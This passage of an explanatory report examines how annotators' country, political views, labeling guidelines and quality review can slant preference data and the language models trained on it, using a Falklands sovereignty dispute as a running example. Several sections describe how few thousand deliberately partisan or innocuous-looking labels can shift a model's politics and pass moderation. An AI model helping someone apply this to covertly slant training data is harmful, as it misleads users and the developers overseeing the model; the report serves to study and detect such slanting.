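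The values that participants preferred in an answer varied widely within each of the five countries, which included Brazil and France, but little between them. The researchers suspect that this is because the prompts were about everyday matters. The original scales came from questions about God, abortion and national pride, on which countries do differ. A question about the Falklands is closer to those than to a request for productivity tips, so nationality may matter more in how annotators rate the answers to it.

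This comparison also leaves out choices of the default answer, which differed a lot between countries. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The default may have suited American tastes better, or translation may have weakened it more than the other answers. Whatever the reason, it would have won most of these choices with an American pool of annotators and about a third with an Indian pool.

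### How similar answers hide disagreement

Zhang and colleagues also had 21 models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and they matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. This limits what annotators can express when they compare model answers. If a grieving user asks for support and both answers are secular, an annotator who would have preferred a religious answer can choose only on other grounds, such as warmth or length, and the label doesn't record that preference.

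The same could happen with the Falklands. If both answers open by saying the islands are British territory, annotators from Buenos Aires and London might both pick the shorter one. A study of their labels would find agreement, even if they would have disagreed about an answer that opened with the sovereignty dispute.

To test how much this matters, the researchers used GPT-4o in place of human annotators to label answers to PRISM prompts according to a single value, such as traditionalism, then trained Llama models on the labels. Training barely moved the models towards the chosen value when the answers were sampled independently from one model or were PRISM's original answers from 21 models. The researchers then asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". After fine-tuning on labels for these answers, the models beat their original versions on the chosen value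 in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both provided the labels and graded the results, so the experiment shows the effect of the candidate answers but not how well human labels would work.

In a consortium, varied answers can bring minority views into the labels, but they also let in any national preference that the labeling state's annotators share. Near-identical answers keep that preference out but leave the model's existing slant in place.

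Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare annotators on identical choices.

### Ratings of offensive and unsafe text

Judging whether a comment is offensive is closer to politics than judging productivity tips. For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate about 4,500 social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated each comment.

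They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is roughly what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and agreement between a region and the others from 0.09 to 0.11. The ratio of within-region to cross-region agreement was highest for sub-Saharan Africa, at 1.36, and North America, at 1.31. It was 1.00 for the "Sinosphere", the Chinese-influenced part of Asia, where people agreed with one another no more than with outsiders. Region has a measurable effect, but two people from the same region disagree almost as much as two people from different ones.

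Davani and colleagues also grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The group with the highest ratio, 1.46, was more distinctive than any region. Members of the group with the lowest, 0.75, agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Shared values can therefore matter more than a shared region, depending on the values.

Most raters in one region sometimes disagreed with most raters in another about whether a comment was offensive. Most raters in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian samples found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, while most in the Indian, Sinosphere, sub-Saharan African and Western European samples did not. A developer who recruited raters in only one of these regions would get a label that most raters in four of the other seven disagreed with.

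However, a regional majority may come from only three people. If opinion on a comment were evenly divided everywhere, eight regional majorities would split four against four about 27% of the time by chance. The researchers also deliberately included many comments that earlier raters had disagreed on. Single examples like this one are therefore weak evidence of a national difference, and the agreement scores across thousands of comments are stronger.

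Use of the option "I do not understand this message" also varied by region. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose it about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. A quality review that drops these responses would remove a slightly larger share of the data from the first three regions, even if it applied the same rule to everyone.

DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, has many more raters per item. In one part, about 70 people from the United States and India rate each conversation, according to *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). With that many raters, a national majority depends much less on chance.

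### Why weak prediction doesn't rule out a slant

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing annotators' backgrounds helps predict their ratings. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators in the United States, who had judged the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of short texts and conversations. The researchers trained a Llama model to predict each person's rating from the text, with or without the person's age, gender, race and education.

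These attributes helped when the model had already seen other ratings by the same person, but an arbitrary ID number helped much more. The attributes added almost nothing for people the model had never seen. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier gains came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which worked like an ID number. Annotators who shared a profile with many others showed no consistent gain.

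Other studies have mixed results. Orlikowski and colleagues cite Biester and colleagues (2022), who found no relevant association with gender across several labeling tasks, and Jiang and colleagues (2024), who found that attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. But Fleisig and colleagues (2023) predicted ratings better from annotators' demographics than from their ID numbers. Effects seem to be strongest when the text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ annotators rate homophobic comments. By analogy, nationality might matter more for a text about the annotator's own country than for a rude email, but *Beyond Demographics* couldn't test this because all its annotators were in the United States.

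Two groups can differ slightly on average even when group membership is a poor predictor of individual answers. Suppose Argentine annotators choose the answer that opens with the dispute 55% of the time and British annotators choose it 45% of the time. Guessing each person's choice from their nationality would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With equal numbers from each country, nationality would explain only 1% of the variation in the labels.

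But a difference too small to predict individual annotators' ratings can still affect a model, because a reward model learns from the whole pool and preference training can magnify small majorities. By the formula in the previous section, with β at 0.1, a model that started at even odds would give this answer 12% of the time after training on an all-British pool and 88% after training on an all-Argentine one.

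As a pool of annotators grows, personal tastes tend to cancel out, leaving the leanings that most members share. In a small pool, though, personal differences can be as large as national ones. Suppose individual Argentines' rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of ten annotators would typically differ from the national average by about 6 points, and the average of 100 by about 2. A consortium that compared ten annotators from each country could easily mistake the tastes of a few unusual people for a national bias, or miss a real one.

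Testing whether a measured difference in ratings carries over to a trained model requires an experiment, such as the one by Ali and colleagues with ratings from the United States and Germany.

### National bias on judging panels

International sport allows a stronger test of whether nationality affects ratings, because judges from different countries score the same performance. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that Olympic judges gave athletes from their own country higher scores than the other judges did. The bias appeared to vary with how much was at stake, how closely the event was scrutinized and how subjective the scoring was.

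He found that ski jumping judges compensated for their colleagues' national bias, whereas figure skating judges appeared to trade votes and score in blocs. Biased judges were also less likely to get Olympic assignments in ski jumping but more likely to get them in figure skating. A labeling agency could similarly discourage or reward bias through its decisions about whom to promote or rehire.

Dropping the highest and lowest scores can correct for one biased judge, but it works poorly against a bloc. Suppose five judges would all honestly give a jump 18 points, but one adds 1.5 for a compatriot. Dropping the extremes removes the inflated score and leaves an average of 18. If two judges add 1.5, one inflated score remains and the average is 18.5, hardly better than the 18.6 from averaging all five.

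Removing outliers also has a drawback when every annotator is honest. Zitzewitz argues that eliminating outlying opinions loses important information, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*. In a labeling pool where most annotators share one state's view, the outliers may be the only people who don't share it.

Figure skating also stopped revealing which judge gave which score. The US figure skating association opposed the change because it would make outside monitoring harder, and the association still discloses judges' scores at national competitions. As Zitzewitz points out, anonymity prevents the most direct test for bias, which compares different judges' scores for the same performance. Preference datasets without annotator IDs have the same problem.

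### What "country" stands for

Ratings in these datasets may differ between countries for reasons other than nationality. Annotators in different countries may also differ in language, political party and employer, and the studies don't all define "country" the same way.

| Study | Basis for country | Language | Source of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Birth and residence, recorded separately | English | Prolific |
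| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | National sample | Local language; Hindi or English in India | YouGov |
| D3CODE | Residence | English | Online survey pool |
| *Beyond Demographics* | United States only | English | Five existing datasets |

None of these categories is the same as citizenship. An Indian citizen working in Qatar would count towards the Arab region in D3CODE. If schooling explains a preference for "Malvinas" over "Falklands", the country where someone grew up matters more than the country where they live. Only PRISM records the two separately.

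Language is harder to separate from country. PRISM and D3CODE kept language constant by recruiting English speakers, but people who do online work in English may resemble one another more than they resemble their compatriots, which would make national differences look too small. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, language mostly changed along with country. India was an exception, but participants there chose between Hindi and English, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would randomly assign bilingual annotators to a language.

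There is even less evidence on whether party affiliation changes ratings. PRISM's demographic questions include religion and education but not party, and *Beyond Demographics* did not test it either. Two annotators from the same country may disagree about a border because they support different parties. A supplier could then change the labels by recruiting from one political camp, without changing the nationalities it reports.

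An annotator's employer could also affect ratings. The participants in PRISM, D3CODE and the YouGov survey answered questions for researchers, not for a government with a stake in the answers. An annotator working for a government that claims the islands might choose differently, even without instructions. To measure that effect, researchers would have to vary who the annotators think they are working for.

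The largest gap in these studies is that none set out to have citizens of two rival states rate the same pair of answers about a territory both claim. PRISM's 22 topics include the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and war in general, but its regional rankings combine all topics. None of the 22 is specifically about the Falklands, Kashmir, Taiwan or Western Sahara, though individual prompts may be. The five countries in Community Alignment include India but not Pakistan, and neither Britain nor Argentina. The comments in D3CODE that name social groups concern religion, gender and sexual orientation, and Davani and colleagues acknowledge that English data probably underrepresents region-specific politics.

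## Experiments that change the preference data

Researchers can test whether differences between annotators' ratings carry over into a model by training copies of it on different people's labels, using the same method, and comparing the copies' answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, did this with raters from the United States and Germany.

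### American and German ratings

The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, 563 living in the United States and 525 in Germany (seven didn't say). Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, many of them hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". An "uncensored" model, which has no safety filtering, wrote the responses, sometimes with an instruction to answer as a Republican voter or as an empathetic person. Participants rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

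The researchers then estimated how each trait of the raters affected their ratings, holding the other traits constant. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, so if half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants.

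Annotators' country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings, according to the regression results in the appendix. It came closest on helpfulness, where Germans' odds of giving a higher rating were 14% lower than Americans' (p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold). The two national samples were about as large as the male and female ones, so the study would probably have detected a national difference as big as the gender difference in toxicity ratings. But Germany and the United States have no dispute about gender, so this is weak evidence about how Argentines and Britons would rate answers on the Falklands.

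### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues next used DPO to train separate models on ratings from liberals and conservatives, women and men, and White and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. The researchers repeated every comparison on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the models' answers.

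| Whose ratings | Quality scored | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals against conservatives | Emotional awareness (0 or 1) | +0.049 |
| White against Black participants | Emotional awareness (0 or 1) | +0.046 |
| Women against men | Toxicity (0 to 1) | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The first means that about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware when the model was trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives'. That gap is more than half the 0.083 gain from training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings. The gender gap was relatively smaller, at about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

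These effects came from very little data. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five responses, so each side of that comparison used at most 690 ratings.

Replacing men's toxicity ratings with women's had no significant effect on emotional awareness (p = 0.86), and replacing conservatives' emotional-awareness ratings with liberals' had none on toxicity (p = 0.50). But models trained on everyone's toxicity ratings gained 0.068 in emotional awareness, almost as much as those trained on emotional awareness directly. If the same is true of political labels, a slant on territorial questions might not show up in tests of how politely a model responds in general.

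The study measured tone and toxicity, not political stance, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on liberals' ratings gives more liberal answers about taxes or abortion. None of its models was trained on ratings from only one country.

Using GPT-4o-mini as the scorer is a further problem, because its standard of emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberals. If so, models trained on liberals' ratings would score higher for that reason alone. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time, but that doesn't settle whose standard the scores reflect. Conservatives might have preferred the answers of the models trained on conservatives' ratings, which the study didn't test.

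### Deliberately partisan labels

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) set out to move models politically left and right. For the right they began with posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and for the left with posts from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, selected the political posts and wrote a prompt to fit each one. It then wrote a preferred and a rejected answer from opposite political sides, so no human annotator chose between them. The right-leaning set had 2,800 such pairs and the left-leaning set 2,300.

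One prompt in the right-leaning set asks how to find credible sources on geopolitical history. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one on the *New York Times* and the BBC. The two answers differ in what they include, as the two Falklands answers do.

Agiza and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on these pairs with DPO, using a single graphics processor. They tested the models repeatedly during training. They used GPT-4 to score answers to a few prompts, such as a request for an opinion of Donald Trump, from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). They also gave the models the Political Compass test, which places people on economic and social axes.

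The models moved in the intended direction on both measures. The researchers chart the movement but don't report an average. When Llama 3 8B learned to imitate the right-leaning posts in an earlier step, the scores came close to 20.

The scored prompts were few and close in subject to the training data, so the scores don't show much about how far the slant would reach. *PoliTune* is also limited evidence about annotators, because every pair in a set favors the same side, which would require annotators who all agree. A national pool that splits 55 to 45, or even 80 to 20, gives a much weaker signal. The experiment shows that a few thousand labels can give a small model a political slant when somebody designs them to.

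The later paper *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) used more formal political text, building left- and right-leaning DPO sets from party manifestos, with 5,000 statements for each side.

### Models trained for one country

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to the consortium case because they train on preferences from different countries. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which asks nationally representative samples about matters such as family, work and religion. Language models turned each person's survey answers into realistic dilemmas, each with one response the person would presumably like and one they wouldn't. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs.

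The researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on a different study of national values and had GPT-5 Mini score the answers. Training reduced the average distance between a model's scores and its country's scores by up to 27.7%. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' answers to be more typical of their country's values. The evaluators saw only the prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so ordinary users would probably notice less of a difference.

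National differences in labels can therefore survive DPO, at least for values. However, the survey respondents never compared two chatbot answers. The models that wrote the pairs were given each respondent's demographic profile, so some of the national differences may come from stereotypes in the models. Agarwal and colleagues checked examples by hand for generic stereotypes, but only having people label the pairs would rule this out.

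In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues did use people's choices. They trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Mexico, on the ratings of PRISM participants from that country. With one of their two starting models, average accuracy in predicting the choices of other participants from the same country rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. The change ranged from a gain of nine points for Mexico to a loss of two for South Africa. Part of the average gain may come from learning how PRISM participants rate answers in general, regardless of nationality.

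They also tried training only on the choices that contradicted the original reward model, reasoning that these were the most distinctive of a country. Average accuracy on all the country's choices fell to 47%, worse than random guessing. A labeling agency that kept only its annotators' most distinctive choices could end up with a reward model that misrepresents those annotators.

Neither experiment concerned a dispute between the countries. Oh and colleagues also didn't use their reward model to train a chatbot.

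Ordinary preference data may have less effect than data built for an experiment. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through the stages after pre-training. Those values mostly formed during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training on popular datasets rarely changed them much. One likely reason, which Zhang and colleagues identified, is that annotators often choose between answers with nearly the same values. In a consortium, the member that writes the example answers could therefore have more influence than the member that later compares answers.

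The training algorithm may matter too. In *Value Drifts*, models trained on the same synthetic preference data expressed different values depending on the algorithm. In *CARE* (2025), which used human preferences to improve models' knowledge of particular cultures, three algorithms performed about equally well. A consortium would have to test its labels with the algorithm it intends to use.

### Labels about facts

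A political slant can also appear when the labels have no political purpose. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: one of scientific facts, one drawn from Wikipedia, one of questions that tend to elicit false answers from models, and one of obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on each dataset.

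The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The gap in scores was usually larger for larger models. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also gave the left-leaning statements higher scores.

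The slant was strong on climate, energy and labor unions, but on taxes and the death penalty the truth-trained models scored the right-leaning statements higher. A single left–right average would hide these differences, just as an average over all territorial disputes could hide opposite slants on the Falklands and Kashmir.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the slant. The first was that the truthfulness data contained political content. They found such content in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the slant remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements share some feature of style, such as more negations. A simple model that scores only short word sequences would pick up such a feature, but its results resembled those of the full reward models on only one dataset, the one that language models had written.

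The cause is unknown. The models may have learned to associate certain political positions with reliable sources during pre-training, so rewarding truth could also reward those positions. Some of the slant could come from the test, because GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side's statements sound more factual. The statements mostly reflect American politics. Fulay and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot with these reward models.

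### Labels about sports, music and money

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used training data even further from politics. He trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to answer the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy learned 98 answers naming teams from coastal American states, and the other learned 99 answers naming teams from the South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. He then asked both models to rate their support for various causes from 0 to 9.

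Both copies' political answers changed, but not as predicted. The copies mostly resembled each other, with no clear tilt to either side. The original model had rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5, while both copies often rated theirs at 0. Both also supported gun rights and abortion more than the original did.

When Terry asked the copies to explain their most unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense. He suggests that the training may have taught them to express opinions of any kind, which the original model usually declined to do, or may have made them less coherent. A third copy trained on favorite colors would have helped separate these effects from any effect of the teams.

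Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, got the result Terry had expected. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers that leaned right or left. The answers were written in dry academic prose, were factually defensible, and passed content moderation. After training, the model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects mostly shifted in the same political direction.

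Data with a practical purpose had a similar effect. Training on 62 business and finance questions produced about three quarters of the original shift, and 50 answers about workplace policy moved the model left by nearly as much as the left-leaning economics data did. Answers about musical taste also had political effects, though with more exceptions.

The contrast with Terry may come from the data. A model can pick up a general outlook from the arguments in an economics answer, but "Clemson football" contains almost nothing to infer one from. The choice of model also matters, since the economics data affected Google's Gemma 3 less. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), fine-tuning on tasks such as summarization and classification also changed the political scores of several models.

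Terry used supervised fine-tuning, as did Graham and colleagues, so their results may not carry over to preference labels. Ali and colleagues did use DPO, and found no significant spread of group differences from one quality to another. But they compared mixed groups whose members often disagreed with each other, whereas Graham and colleagues used answers that all took the same side.

### Steering a model and proving intent

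Anyone who steers a model on one topic needs to check its answers on others too, because the side effects are hard to predict from the training data. Even data meant to be neutral can have side effects. The economics dataset that Graham and colleagues wrote to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right.

A developer can preview the side effects before any training by putting five of the training examples into the original model's prompt and asking it about other subjects. In the experiments, the answers usually indicated the direction of the later shift, but they understated its size and sometimes missed a shift altogether. Adding an equal amount of ordinary training data halved the shift caused by the left-leaning economics answers and removed most of the shift caused by the right-leaning answers.

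For a consortium that suspects its labeling supplier, these results make a slanted model poor evidence of intent. A tilt towards Argentina's position might come from partisan labels, or from labels that reward accuracy or a particular style. Harmless-looking labels aren't proof of good faith either. Graham and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately assemble data that passes moderation and still shifts a model's politics.

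The members could test whether the supplier's labels caused the tilt towards Argentina by training two copies of the model, one with those labels and one with labels on the same prompts from another source. If only the first copy tilts towards Argentina, and does so in repeated runs, the supplier's labels caused the tilt. The comparison wouldn't show whether the supplier intended it. For that, the members would need evidence of what the supplier knew, such as its internal instructions or the results of a preview it ran before delivering the labels.

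### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which real annotators from rival states judge the same answers about a territory both states claim, and researchers then train a full-scale model on each group's labels. That experiment would settle the question most directly. The closest studies either used people who weren't rivals or had language models write the partisan answers.

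To study the Falklands dispute, researchers could recruit annotators in Argentina, Britain and a third country with no stake in it. All of them would follow the same guidelines and compare the same answers. Those answers would have to differ in framing for a national preference to show. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two countries' choices would take roughly 1,600 independent labels from each country, and more if each annotator gave many labels.

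The researchers would then train copies of one model on pools with different shares of Argentine annotators, such as none, 20%, 60% and all. They would need to repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance. The test prompts should use both "Falklands" and "Malvinas" and include disputes that no annotator saw. People from all three countries should score the answers without knowing which model wrote them, so that the results don't depend on one scorer's idea of neutrality.

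Small-scale experiments could understate or overstate the effect of the labels. The slant that Fulay and colleagues found usually grew with model size, so a small model might show less of it than a large one. But Ali and colleagues, like Agiza and colleagues, used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a finished model. A commercial pipeline would mix the same labels with a great deal of other data, which could dilute their effect. A university could afford the labels, but probably not training at that scale. A developer that has kept records of its annotators' countries could run a first version with labels it already owns.

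## Experiments that change the instructions and the review

A labeling supplier can keep the same annotators but change what it asks them or which of their answers it passes on. Researchers have tested both changes, though mostly with offensive posts, reading questions and driving games rather than chatbot answers about politics.

### Asking for an opinion or prescribing an answer

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labeling guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own view, so the labels work like survey responses. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply a single view that the guidelines set out in detail. For a question about the Falklands, annotators might choose the answer they think is fairer under a descriptive guideline, and the answer that names the governing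 state first under a prescriptive one.

The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

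| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) is low for the opinion group because one label was much more common than the other. Judging from the figures, two annotators in that group would have agreed about two thirds of the time by chance.

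Annotators in the control group agreed with each other no more than those in the opinion group, so the detail in the guidelines seems to have raised agreement. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little instruction tend to rely on their own views. A consortium that only told its annotators to "prefer balanced answers" would probably get each annotator's own idea of balance.

High agreement shows that annotators applied a rule consistently, but not that the rule was fair. Low agreement under prescriptive guidelines means that somebody made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap, while under descriptive guidelines it may just mean that people hold different opinions. A supplier that asks for opinions and then treats unusual ones as poor work is mixing the two approaches.

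### Examples, screens and questions

Guidelines often include worked examples, and people copy them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for which workers had written test questions after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, the most common word pattern in each set of examples appeared in 73% of the examples and in about 60% of the workers' questions. In the part of one dataset about the length of events, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

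Some patterns may be common because they suit the task. To check this, the researchers compared questions that workers wrote with and without seeing examples for two of the datasets. The pattern was much less common without examples.

These results are about writing questions, so they apply more directly to writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning than to comparing answers. If every sample answer about territory in the consortium's guidelines opened with the history of the claim, the writers might open their own answers about Kashmir or Western Sahara the same way.

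The layout of a task can also change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 US annotators to five versions of a task with the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions. One version put the questions about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen. The others separated them, either tweet by tweet or in two passes through an annotator's whole batch.

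Annotators labeled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when they used the single screen, and 33.5% when they judged the whole batch for hate speech before judging it for offensive language. They found offensive language in 59.0% of tweets when they looked for it first and 54.4% when they looked for it second, perhaps because they were tired by then.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each version. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the resulting models scored between 0.75 and 0.84 when labeling hate speech in new tweets. Some of the disagreement may come from chance differences between training runs rather than from layout. Kern and colleagues also cite survey research in which questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than questions about facts. Layout may therefore affect a comparison of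 two answers about sovereignty more than a check of a date.

More recent experiments have tested how instructions affect preference labels, though not in politics. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its goal. It can earn more points in one clip than in another but make worse decisions, so which clip is better depends on how one judges them.

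After the researchers trained participants to use a particular standard, the participants' choices followed it closely, although the game's scoring stayed the same. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant in some settings but not others. But when participants had to apply the training to a new game, their choices no longer followed the standard, possibly because the task was too tiring.

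Background information, like labeling rules, can affect annotators' preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared clips of a simulated self-driving car, and changing their beliefs about the car's abilities changed their preferences. A supplier might get a similar effect by telling annotators something about the chatbot or its users, but a study of driving clips is weak evidence for that.

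When a model does the grading, the rubric takes the place of the guidelines. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which slightly rewording a prompt without changing its meaning substantially altered AI judges' verdicts, and reordering the answers reversed some verdicts. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) argues that edits to a rubric can shift a judge's labels and thereby the model trained on them. Reading a rubric is therefore not enough to predict its effect, so the consortium would also need to run the old and new versions on the same answers and compare the verdicts.

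### Which labels survive review

Removing annotators who contradict themselves can change the result, even though it sounds politically neutral. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filter using PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts, but the researchers found that inconsistent annotators' ratings leaned in a particular direction, so removing them does more than reduce noise.

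Ghafouri and colleagues still recommend excluding or downweighting some of these ratings, because they doubt that all of them express real preferences. They cite a 1964 study of public opinion in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. An annotator who has never thought about the Falklands may also answer at random. If so, filtering for consistency would favor annotators who already have firm views, and a country that teaches its claim in school may have more such annotators.

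A supplier also has to decide what to do when annotators disagree. Ali and colleagues, whose experiments with American and German raters the previous section described, tested five ways of handling disagreement in toxicity ratings. They had ratings of 1,761 responses from an average of 3.1 people each, and the raters gave different scores in about 85% of cases. They trained models with DPO on the ratings prepared in each way and compared them with the same models before training.

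| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater's score at random | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But the models trained only on responses that all raters agreed on had far less data. If raters differed on 85% of responses, only about 260 of the 1,761 were left. The researchers don't report the size of each training set, and they didn't train a model on a random sample of the same size as the full-agreement set, so we can't tell how much of the weak result comes from removing disagreement rather than from having less data.

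The remaining responses were probably unusual, too. Two raters agree more easily than five, so responses with few raters were more likely to remain. Clear-cut cases, such as an obvious threat, were also more likely to remain than borderline ones.

The amount of data explains the other results less well. Averaging, majority voting and random selection each leave one score per response, yet averaging, which uses every rating, worked much better than the other two. Three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different scores, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, so a majority vote often used only one person's rating. That may be why majority voting did little better than picking one rater.

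These methods also change how one-sided a set of political labels is. In the worked example, 60% of the annotators in the pool came from member A, and the pool preferred X, the answer that opens with the dispute of 1833, 66% of the time. If three annotators from that pool independently judge each of 1,000 similar pairs, the labels are as follows.

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels left | X wins |
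|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels | 3,000 | 66% |
| Keep one at random | 1,000 | 66% |
| Take a majority vote | 1,000 | 73% |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 327 | 88% |

Three annotators all choose X 29% of the time (0.66³) and all choose Y only 4% of the time (0.34³), so X wins about 88% of unanimous pairs. The smaller dataset may train the model less effectively, as in the toxicity experiment, but it favors one side much more strongly. The effect is small in the pool with only 20% of annotators from A, where X wins 52% of the time. A majority vote raises X's share to 53%, and requiring unanimity raises it to 56%.

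The number of options on the rating scale also matters. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with two-point ratings. However, everyone in the study used the five-point scale. Ali and colleagues converted those ratings to the shorter scales, dropping every neutral rating for the two-point version. The experiment therefore measures the effect of discarding information, and people given only two options might have answered differently.

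Dropping neutral ratings, as OpenAI did with ties for InstructGPT, can make opinion look more divided than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators find two answers about the Falklands, X and Y, equally fair, while 24 prefer X and 16 prefer Y. Once the neutral ratings are dropped, X gets 60% of the remaining labels.

### How review teaches the expected answer

Quality review can also change labels that no reviewer reads. For example, an annotator who would honestly choose X in 40% of territorial pairs might work for an agency that hides 50 gold questions among every 1,000 pairs and marks X as correct in all 50. Annotators there must get 80% of the gold questions right to keep their jobs.

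At first, the annotator scores about 40% and gets a warning with the corrected answers. From these, the annotator learns that answers opening with the dispute pass the test. The gold questions look like any other pair, so the annotator can't treat them differently, and the safest course is to choose X at least 80% of the time on all pairs. By testing 50 pairs, the agency has then changed about 400 labels.

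Agreement scores can have the same effect without an answer key. If an annotator's colleagues choose X 80% of the time, a vote for Y will match a randomly chosen colleague's vote only 20% of the time. An annotator who needs a high score therefore does better by guessing what the others will choose. As more people do this, agreement rises and anyone who still chooses Y stands out more. The agency can then show the other members an excellent agreement score as proof of quality.

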